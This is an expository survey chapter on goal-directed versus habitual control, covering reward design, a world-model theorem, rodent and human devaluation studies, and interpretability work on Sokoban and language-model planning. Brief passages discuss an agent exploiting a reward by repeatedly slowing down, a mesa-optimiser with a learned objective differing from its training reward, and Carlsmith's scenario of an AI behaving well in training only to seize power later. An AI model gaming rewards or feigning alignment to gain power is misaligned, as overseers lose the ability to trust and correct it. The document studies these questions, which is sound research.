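Combining the behaviours for two goals may not achieve both goals. In Abel and Ho's example, one goal is for a rat to collect a small blue cheese and a big cheese, and the other is for it to collect a small pink cheese and the same big cheese. Suppose that the big cheese is four metres straight ahead, and the small ones are two metres ahead, the blue two metres to the left and the pink two metres to the right. The best route for either goal bends to one side and back. Averaging the two routes gives a straight line to the big cheese,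 which misses both small ones. If the rat combines the goals first, it can plan a route from one small cheese to the other and then to the big one.

This example doesn't prove a general result, and averaging is a crude way to combine behaviours. Schoppers (1989), in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, reported that universal plans for two goals can be reused without modification in a plan for both. His method limits the circumstances in which each plan may run, so that neither undoes the other's work. But someone or something has to work out those limits, and in his system a planner does so from descriptions of the actions' effects. Kaelbling's rule for the hammer and the saw likewise depended on a programmer who knew what each program was for.

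Stored goals are easy to combine, but an agent that pursues the combination efficiently may do something its designer didn't want. Abel and Ho describe a runner whose long-term goal is to finish a marathon in under four hours, and who adds the goal of improving on the previous day's time. If each improvement brings a reward and getting slower carries no penalty, the best strategy is to repeatedly get slower and then improve. To prevent this, the runner also needs an aversion to getting slower.

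Some formats for goals can't express a requirement that is easy to state as rules. Abel and Ho cite an earlier theorem about one such format, rewards that depend only on the current situation. Suppose a robot passes through two doorways in turn, endlessly, and its owner wants it to keep left at both or right at both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the amounts that always keeping left or always keeping right at the first doorway adds to its long-term reward, and let L₂ and R₂ be those for the second. The acceptable habits earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, while the unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. The two pairs have the same sum, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable habits earn more than both unacceptable ones. A goal that could refer to the robot's previous choice would solve the problem.

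### What competence at many goals requires

The grid robot needed either a large table or a map to reach any target around walls. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the table and the map have more in common than their formats suggest. If an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its choices contain the information needed to reconstruct a model of its world. The theorem makes these assumptions:

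- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probability of each outcome stays the same over time.
- The agent can observe the full state of the environment.
- The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far as inputs and returns an action. The same inputs always produce the same action.
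- The goals include sequences of up to *n* subgoals, where *n* is more than 1, and choices between such sequences.
- For every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let *P* be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can ask the agent what it would do for different goals can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

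√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose a robot's attempt to move north works 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1. If the robot is competent at sequences of up to 10 subgoals, the error is at most 0.20. For sequences of up to 101 subgoals, it is at most 0.06.

To estimate how often an action works, the method offers the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the robot can either press button A and then have its northward move work at most *k* times in ten attempts, or press button B and then have the move work more than *k* times. The button it presses first indicates which outcome is more likely. If the move works 80 percent of the time, the chance of at most seven successes is 32 percent, and the chance of at most eight is 62 percent. A perfect agent would therefore press B when *k* is 7 and A when *k* is 8, and the switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8.

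Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents became competent at longer sequences. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not extend to agents competent only at goals for the next step. Even if such an agent always makes the best possible choice, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

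*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and agents that choose partly at random. For random choices, δ has to be below one half, because in the example of the two buttons, an agent that tossed a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success without any information about the world. Cifuentes also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough, since the agent needs to be competent only at choices between two sequences.

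Richens and colleagues present their result as evidence against Brooks's view that agents can achieve general intelligence without learning a model of the world. The result limits that view, but it doesn't apply to Pengi or the lamp-following robot, which have one fixed purpose and don't take goals as inputs. As Richens and colleagues point out, it also doesn't show that an agent uses a model to plan. A vast table with a suitable action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner would. By David Kirsh's criterion, the model in such a table would be implicit, because estimating it more accurately takes more questions.

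The theorem also leaves open whether the agent stores a goal. The person asking the questions supplies the goals, so they don't have to be inferred from behaviour, but the agent need not have any of its own. A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input at every step, so the goal must remain available until the task is finished. The agent's memory could provide it, or a user could repeat the instruction each time.

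## Tests for goals and habits in animals and people

Richens and colleagues' theorem relies on giving an agent one goal after another and recording its choices. Researchers can't assign goals to a rat this way, so psychologists start with behaviour that has two possible explanations. A hungry rat that presses a lever that delivers food may have learned that pressing produces food, and may press because it wants some. Psychologists call this a goal-directed action. Or the rat may have acquired a rule that triggers a press whenever it sees the lever. They call this a habit, because the rule contains no information about food and triggers the press whether or not the rat still wants any. Both kinds of rat keep pressing as long as they want the food, so a researcher has to change the conditions to tell them apart.

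### Spoiling the food

Outcome devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome:

1. Train the animal to perform an action that produces a certain food.
2. Take the lever away and make the food unattractive, either by letting the animal eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea.
3. Return the animal to the lever and count its presses, without delivering any food.

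Because there is no lever in step 2, the animal never experiences a press followed by a bad result. A rule that links the sight of the lever to pressing therefore does not weaken. The animal has a reason to press less only if it can combine the knowledge that pressing produces this food with the knowledge that this food is now bad. Step 3 omits the food because an animal that pressed and got something sickening could learn to stop by trial and error.

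Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. The two foods came on separate days in one experiment and alternated within each session in another. Adams and Dickinson then conditioned an aversion to the lever food in one group of rats and to the free food in a control group. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the controls.

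The control group rules out general illness or a dislike of the surroundings as explanations for the difference, because all the rats had learned to dislike a food they knew from the experiment. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The difference counts against the theory that a reward merely strengthens the link between lever and press without becoming part of what the animal learns.

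### When training produces a habit

Adams found in 1982 that the effect of devaluation depends on practice. He compared rats that had made 100 food-rewarded presses with rats that had made 500, according to *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011). After devaluation, the rats with less training pressed less, while those with more training pressed as often as rats whose food had not been devalued. This is roughly what one would expect if practice compiles reasoning into rules, as it does in ACT-R and Soar.

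Sensitivity to devaluation depends on more than the amount of practice. Colwill and Rescorla reported in the 1980s that rats trained with a choice of actions for different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation despite extensive training. Klossek and colleagues tested the effect of choice on 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies on a screen to play clips from two cartoons. Half of the children always saw both butterflies, one for each cartoon, and the other half saw one at a time. Every child earned about ten clips from each cartoon, which took six or seven minutes.

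The researchers then played clips from one cartoon over and over to make it less appealing. In the test, both butterflies were on the screen, but neither played a clip. Children who had trained with a choice of butterflies preferred the one for the other cartoon, whereas children who had trained with one butterfly at a time showed no effect of the repetition. A few minutes of training can produce behaviour that looks habitual.

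Long training doesn't guarantee a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats given alcohol before a test pressed less for it even after at least 100 training sessions. The frequency of rewards may also matter. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, extensively trained rats were sensitive to devaluation if food became available every 90 seconds on average, but not if it did so every 15 seconds. But the rats on the faster schedule also received more food in total.

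### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the outcome as attractive as before but changes whether the action helps to produce it. The usual measure of the relation is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If ΔP is positive, acting makes the outcome more likely. If it is zero, acting makes no difference, and if it is negative, the agent does better by not acting. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people to press a key for coins. Pressing earned coins with a probability of 0.6 per second and not pressing earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. In the test, pressing still earned coins with a probability of 0.6, but not pressing now earned them with a probability of 0.9, so ΔP was −0.3. Over a two-minute block, someone who kept pressing could expect 72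 rewards, and someone who did nothing could expect 108.

In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) used both tests on the same mice, which pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. After some initial training, one group had two days on the final reward schedule and another, the overtrained group, had seven. The researchers then let the mice drink one flavour freely before each devaluation test. Mice with less training pressed less after drinking the flavour they were working for than after drinking the other, while overtrained mice pressed about equally often after either. In the other test, a drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed the lever, which restarted the timer. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks.

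Dickinson and Bernard Balleine draw two criteria for goal-directed action from tests of these kinds. The action must depend on knowledge that it produces the outcome, and on how much the agent currently wants that outcome. Contingency degradation tests the first criterion, and devaluation tests the second, though an agent must meet both to pass a devaluation test. Rewards continue during contingency degradation, so a system without any knowledge of outcomes can gradually learn to hold back because doing so brings more reward. The results therefore mainly show how quickly the agent adjusts, a problem that devaluation avoids.

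Brain lesions can impair one kind of control and spare the other. Much of the evidence concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine found in the mid-2000s that rats with damage to its outer part remained sensitive to devaluation after training that gave other rats a habit, while damage to its inner part made rats insensitive. Manusky and colleagues inhibited the outer part in overtrained mice without destroying it, and the mice became sensitive to both of the study's tests again. This suggests that the mice still had the knowledge needed for goal-directed control. According to Molinero and colleagues, damage to the hippocampus and related structures can make rats insensitive to contingency degradation but leave them sensitive to devaluation, so the two tests don't measure a single ability.

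### Stored values and calculated values

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe the same contrast as one between model-free and model-based control. A model-free controller stores a number for each action and adjusts it after each result:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the stored value of the action, r is the reward that followed and α is a learning rate. The utilities of rules in later versions of ACT-R change in much the same way. A model-based controller instead stores a world model, which includes the probability that each action leads to each outcome. When it has to choose, it calculates the value of an action as

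sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × current value of the outcome

Suppose a rat gets a food pellet from 50 percent of its presses on the left lever and sugar water from 40 percent of its presses on the right lever. Each reward is worth 1 to the rat. A researcher then pairs the pellets with illness, which lowers their value to −1.

| | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar water) | Choice |
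|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, before | 0.5 | 0.4 | Left |
| Model-based, before | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Left |
| Model-free, after | 0.5 | 0.4 | Left |
| Model-based, after | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Right |

The model-free rat still chooses the left lever because the lever's stored value hasn't changed. The rat has stored only the number 0.5, with no record that it came from pellets, so it can't correct the number when pellets become unpleasant.

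The same example shows why the details of the procedure matter. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press lowers the left lever's stored value by a tenth, to 0.45, 0.405 and then 0.36, so the model-free rat switches to the right lever after three presses. A model-free rat whose pellets are still good does the same, so researchers need to compare the results with those for an outcome they haven't devalued. If they delivered pellets during the test, a single one would lower the stored value to 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.5) = 0.35. The model-free rat would then switch almost at once and could be mistaken for a goal-directed one.

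Stored values save time, as a lookup table does. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* builds a model on this advantage and applies it to the rat experiments. The simulated rat has to press a lever and then enter the food tray to get a reward of 1, which becomes −1 after devaluation. In the model, slow calculation is worthwhile early in training, when the stored values are unreliable, but becomes less so as they improve.

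### Five failures with people

If practice has this effect on people too, long training should make them less sensitive to devaluation. Tricomi and colleagues reported this result in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, then ate one of them until they were full. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried to produce the effect five times between 2011 and 2016 and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 2 training trials with each signal and some had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 for the other wrist,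 and the extra training made no significant difference.

Another experiment used unpleasant noises and up to 96 trials per signal, with similar results. In a third, participants learned which key earned which coin, practising some pairs 32 times and others 160 times. A "stock market crash" then made some coins costly to collect, but participants were no worse at withholding the key presses they had practised more. The remaining two experiments repeated Tricomi and colleagues' task and did not reproduce their finding.

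Two other groups, led by Pool and by Gera, also failed to reproduce it. Most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, however long they had trained. Both groups suggested that one day of training was enough to create a habit in many people, so further training could have little effect.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) explain this more simply by suggesting that many of those participants still wanted the food. Someone who is full may press a key to earn a snack for later, or because collecting more seems to be the point of the experiment. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds worth money, then told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 people, 71 fell into a group that clearly adjusted its behaviour, including 77 percent of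 those who trained for three days but only 56 percent of those who trained for one.

The participants who changed their behaviour least also tended to rate the devalued item as less unpleasant (a correlation of 0.32). When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier datasets, they found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between changes in how much people liked the snacks and changes in their key presses. These correlations leave much of the variation unexplained, but they undermine the idea that everyone who kept pressing had a habit.

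Contingency degradation has not solved the problem. Molinero and colleagues found no effect of overtraining in any of three preregistered experiments. In one, 50 participants practised with one symbol for 24 blocks and another for 6. When pressing became counterproductive, their response rates fell from 0.90 to 0.38 per second for the more practised symbol and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other.

At least one attempt to induce habits in people through longer training has succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a mobile game played in everyday life made people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was also associated with goal-directed behaviour, although researchers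 usually equate model-free control with habit.

### Habits under time pressure

People may form habits in these experiments but override them before acting. *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* (Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues, 2019) tested this by controlling how long people had to prepare each response. Twenty-two participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar letters and practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the letters. When they could respond at their own pace, participants needed about 44 trials to master the new arrangement, compared with 40 after minimal practice, so they seemed to have no habit.

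In the next test, participants had to press a key in time with the last of four tones. The letter appeared 0 to 1.2 seconds before that tone. Participants guessed when they had less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare. They often pressed the old key when they had 300 to 600 milliseconds, and usually pressed the new one when they had longer. During the first 300 milliseconds in which accurate responses were possible, old-key errors were 25 percentage points more common after four days of practice than after minimal practice.

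Hardwick and colleagues explain these errors by separating the preparation of a movement from its start. Suppose a letter makes the old response ready after 400 milliseconds, and the new response replaces it after 555. Someone who has to act at 450 milliseconds will press the old key, and someone who can wait until 600 will press the new one. In a further experiment, 14 people who practised for 20 days made more old-key errors under time pressure. In their model, the old response became ready sooner, which left more time in which it could show, so the habit didn't need to become harder to override to produce the extra errors.

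Unlike devaluation, however, this method changed which key was correct while participants still wanted to press the correct one. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods after identical training. Over six days and 1,440 trials, participants learned whether to contact each of four organisations by phone or bicycle to earn pictures of faces or landscapes. For 28 participants, two of the organisations then changed their preferred method of contact. Another 29 learned that one kind of picture was no longer wanted, so they should not contact the organisations that led to it.

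When the method of contact had changed, people often gave the old response under time pressure, but the rate fell by 28 percentage points between the shortest and longest preparation times. When the picture had lost its value, responses to the unwanted organisations rose slightly with more time. People withheld their response on about 83 percent of these trials even when they had the least time.

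Part of the reason is that people who are short of time often fail to respond at all, which looks like self-control when the correct choice is to do nothing. After Rafei and colleagues corrected for this, their measure of habit did fall with more preparation time in the devaluation task, but only by about 0.06, compared with 0.41 in the other task. Time pressure is therefore a good way to show that an old response is still active, but it gives much weaker evidence that people act without regard to the outcome.

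More practice might make a response harder to withhold. Rafei and colleagues cite work by Du and Haith in which people had trouble withholding a response only when the experiment used associations they had learned long before, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

### Rules that pass and goals that fail

A designer who expected a devaluation test could build a robot that passed it with a single rule: if the lever is present and pellets are good, press the lever. The robot would stop pressing if "good" were changed to "bad" in its working memory, even though it has no record of what its actions produce, like the lamp-following robot.

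One could expose this robot by swapping the outcomes of two levers. Suppose it has a similar rule for a right lever that yields sugar water. It is then told, without pressing either lever, that the left lever now yields sugar water and the right one pellets. If pellets become bad, a model-based robot will avoid the right lever, but the robot with the two rules will avoid the left one because its rules still connect pellets with that lever.

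Such a rule is a less likely explanation of Adams and Dickinson's results. Their rats had never pressed the lever for food they disliked, so rewards during training could not have taught them to check whether the food was still good. A more general tendency to avoid reminders of anything sickening is harder to rule out. If the lever reminded the rats of the food, this tendency might have made them press less even if they used no knowledge of what pressing did.

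Abel and Ho call the flexible combination of goals with new knowledge "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior", and cite devaluation as a way to test for it. By that standard, an agent that passes a devaluation test and also responds correctly to exchanged levers, new foods and blocked routes provides much stronger evidence of goal-directed behavior than one that passes only the devaluation test.

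Even then, passing the test doesn't show that the agent keeps a goal in memory. A model-based controller can recalculate the values of its actions at every choice and store no goal in between. Evidence that people keep unfinished goals in memory comes from other experiments, such as those that interrupt them in the middle of a puzzle.

An agent may fail a devaluation test for reasons other than habit. The outcome may still be attractive, as it probably was for some of the people who had eaten their fill of a snack. The agent may also have forgotten which action leads to which outcome. Rafei and colleagues tested participants on which organisation led to which picture. They scored 93 percent at the start of training but 79 percent just before the devaluation test. Once the researchers excluded two people who seemed to be doing the opposite of what they were told, participants with poorer knowledge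 made significantly more apparent habit errors. These participants may have been trying to obtain the right picture but been mistaken about which organisation led to it.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do poorly on devaluation tests, possibly because they form habits unusually easily. But if the amount of practice barely affects scores on these tests, as de Wit and colleagues found, the cause may instead be weak goal-directed control.

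A single activity can also involve both habitual and goal-directed control. Kool and colleagues (2018) give the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic reports before leaving work, which helps her plan a route home. If the roads are closed and she has decided to stay overnight, she may check the reports anyway. On other days, the route she chooses still depends on where she wants to go.

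## Goals and rules inside neural networks and language model agents

Researchers can record and change every number inside an artificial neural network, whereas psychologists have to infer what a rat knows from its choices. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes on a result called its activation. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. Nobody writes rules or goals into the network, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether it contains anything like them.

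A system's behaviour doesn't settle whether it pursues a goal or only follows rules. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* points out that a program could solve mazes with good heuristics or by systematic search. It calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate its workings into a goal and a process that pursues the goal. STRIPS fits this description and the lamp-following robot doesn't, but it is seldom obvious whether a trained network does.

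### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually look for information in a network by probing. They run the network on many examples, record its activations, and train a much simpler program, the probe, to predict something from them. A linear probe calculates a score for each possible answer *k*:

score of *k* = w_k · g + b_k

Here g is the list of activations, and w_k and b_k are numbers that the probe learns for that answer. Suppose g is (2, 1), the weights for "left" are (1, −1), the weights for "right" are (0, 2), and both values of b are zero. "Left" scores 2 − 1 = 1 and "right" scores 0 + 2 = 2, so the probe predicts "right".

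If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract. But the probe is separate from the network, just as the engineer who works out a thermostat's target from its rules is separate from the thermostat. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, though the task needs no planning. The paper also cites evidence that probes can decode information that a network never uses.

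To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to intervene. They can set certain activations to zero (ablation), add a chosen vector to them, or replace them with activations from a run on a different input (patching). If the behaviour then changes as expected from the decoded information, the network was using it. Researchers also need to compare the result with the effect of random changes, since almost any damage to a network affects its behaviour.

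### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a model of the game. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. A network that plans would also improve with extra time, but so might one that uses a complicated set of heuristics.

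Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of this kind in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and it updates them three times before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never.

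Each of the main probes received only the 32 activations for a single square. They did far better than probes given the raw board, so they weren't simply solving the puzzle themselves. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped an unworkable route for a longer one. When the network had to stand still for five moves before starting, the probes' predictions grew more accurate over the 15 extra updates.

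Bush and colleagues then tried to change the routes. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long way round, and 200 in which one box could. The network normally takes the short way. To redirect it, they added a probe's weights to the activations for particular squares:

g′ = g + w_k

They added the weights for "never" on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction leading along it. The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route.

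| Layer changed | Player's route, probe's weights | Player's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random weights came from untrained probes, and their success varied widely between probes. The gap is still large enough to conclude that the network acts on the routes the probes decode.

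Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found where another such network stores its routes and could read them without probes. Each of the network's 96 channels holds one number for every square. In a channel for "down", a high number on a square means the network will push a box down from there. They classed 59 of the 96 as path channels, which together hold the plan.

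When Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. Directly changing the box channels made the network take a different action in 86.3 percent of attempts, compared with 82.5 percent for the best box probe. For the player's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 percent. They attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

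They also worked out how the network constructs a route:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short stretches of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend each stretch by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target, and prefer to continue straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths lead a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

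The second step requires information about where a push leads, so the weights contain part of a world model, although training never supplied one. This step also resembles the backward search in STRIPS, except that the network extends many paths at once. Because they understood the mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues could predict the effect of altering it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

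The plan in this network is explicit because other parts of the network read it, compare it with alternatives and revise it. The goal is harder to classify. Several channels mark the positions of the targets, but Taufeeque and colleagues describe no separate structure that represents the aim of getting boxes onto them. That aim is built into the weights that start a path at every target. The network resembles a version of Nilsson's *goto* robot that stores its destination as data but has the instruction to go there wired in.

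The network's preference for short routes is implicit. During training, each step reduced its reward by 0.1, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect a route's length. The network chooses short routes because they connect a box to a target in fewer updates, before a longer route can. Taufeeque and colleagues used this fact to make the network choose the longer of two routes. They call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term for an AI that learns to pursue goals by internal reasoning, and note that its learned objective differs slightly from the training reward.

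### Planned rhymes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To end a line of verse with a rhyme, it could write up to the last word and then choose one that fits, or it could choose the rhyme first. Hanna and Ameisen recount how Lindsey and colleagues studied this in 2025 in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

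Lindsey and colleagues broke the model's activations into features, patterns that each tend to accompany one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them changed the last word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, the next line ended with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. In one poem that opens with falling rain, the second line changed from "Nature's symphony, enchanting us all" to "And all the world is wet and green". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

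Hanna and Ameisen use these results to define planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that suit it. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so representing "Austin" early needn't involve backward planning.

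Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the largest model, with 14 billion weights, produced "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the middle-sized models. The larger models rhymed couplets more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found no backward planning in that task.

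In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probing and patching on couplets and got different results from the two methods. Probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. The second line switched to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models switched only when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so they were still getting the rhyme from that word.

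The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of couplets and has an uncertainty range of 48 to 78 percent, but the contrast with the other two models is much larger than that. Ma and Rui also traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. Substituting only those five gave the new rhyme in 57 percent of samples. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports further planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku. Models that rhyme about equally well may therefore differ in whether they plan, and a probe alone would have suggested that all three large models plan.

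### Arithmetic by many small rules

Other abilities seem to rest on something closer to condition-action rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They studied four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, which treats every number up to 1,000 as a single token. They patched one component at a time to find the parts that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced everything else with average activations, the model kept 96 percent of its performance.

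Within those parts, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 percent of the total, do most of the computation. Each responds to a pattern in the numbers and makes certain answers more likely. One responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are related in some simple way.

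A few such units can together pick out an answer that none of them calculates. Suppose one unit favours results from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those from 120 to 160. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a bag of heuristics. Their automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the most important units to a recognisable pattern.

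They checked that the units do what the patterns suggest. Disabling all the units of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't collapse, partly because each problem fits several patterns. When they disabled 25 units per layer that were relevant to a particular problem in Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, accuracy fell almost to zero. When a model answered wrongly, units still matched the problem but gave the right number too little support.

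The units closely resemble production rules, since each pairs a condition with an effect. The main difference is in conflict resolution. A classic production system selects one matching rule to carry out, whereas here every matching unit contributes and the model outputs the number with the highest total. No unit represents the goal of getting the sum right. Training kept the units that helped produce correct sums, much as Nilsson kept the rules that led to his robot's goal.

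Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories of pattern, which may have made the units look tidier than they are. The models also had to answer immediately. The results therefore don't describe a model that writes out its working and can carry digits from column to column, and they don't establish a limit on what such a model can do in mathematics.

### Clean and messy goals

A Sokoban network that builds routes and a language model that adds with hundreds of small rules suggest different pictures of what a more capable system might contain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two possibilities in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A system with clean goal-directedness has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its world model and its ability to reason about means and ends. If the goal in the slot changed, the same engine would pursue the new one. A system with messy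 goal-directedness acts on a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, so there may be no clear line between what it wants, believes and can do.

Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction and treats it as a matter of degree. He places people in the middle. They can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie without deciding to, and a bond trader may rely on rules of thumb that would fail in another market. Explicit reasoning suits an agent that must adapt to many environments, while local rules suit one that must act quickly in a few familiar ones. Ginsberg and Schoppers disagreed over universal plans for similar reasons.

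He illustrates the messy case with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages so he can donate them to animal charities. Fred enjoys doing the work efficiently. They have the same general abilities, but Bob will probably do the job worse because his compassion affects how he handles the animals. If abilities and values mix in this way, giving an agent a new goal may also change how well it performs.

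The distinction matters for Carlsmith's question of whether an AI might behave well in training only to gain power later. Such an AI's good behaviour couldn't consist entirely of fixed habits, because the AI would have to be ready to drop it when an opportunity arose. The distinction also matters for training, because in a messy system there may be no small change to the weights that would replace one goal with another and leave everything else working.

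The Sokoban network partly fits both categories. Its targets are data, so its planning machinery can work with any arrangement of them. But its aim of filling the targets and its preference for short routes are both spread through its weights.

### A map and a plan in a language model

Arghal and colleagues looked for both parts of Carlsmith's clean picture in GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose tendency to move toward useless keys makes its goal hard to specify from behaviour. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per cell. It wrote out some reasoning and chose one move, then repeated this until it reached the goal square or ran out of steps. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and ranged from open floors to mazes.

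The share of the model's moves that were on a shortest route fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest, and from 100 percent on open floors to 66.6 percent in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model was therefore responding to the layout of the task rather than to incidental features such as which side the goal was on.

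Three versions of the task added a key:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, key needed | 100% | 100% |
| No door, key useless | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |

In the third version, the model reached the goal slightly more often (75.5 percent of the time) when Arghal and colleagues removed the key. They suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the key must come first, even when the grid had no door.

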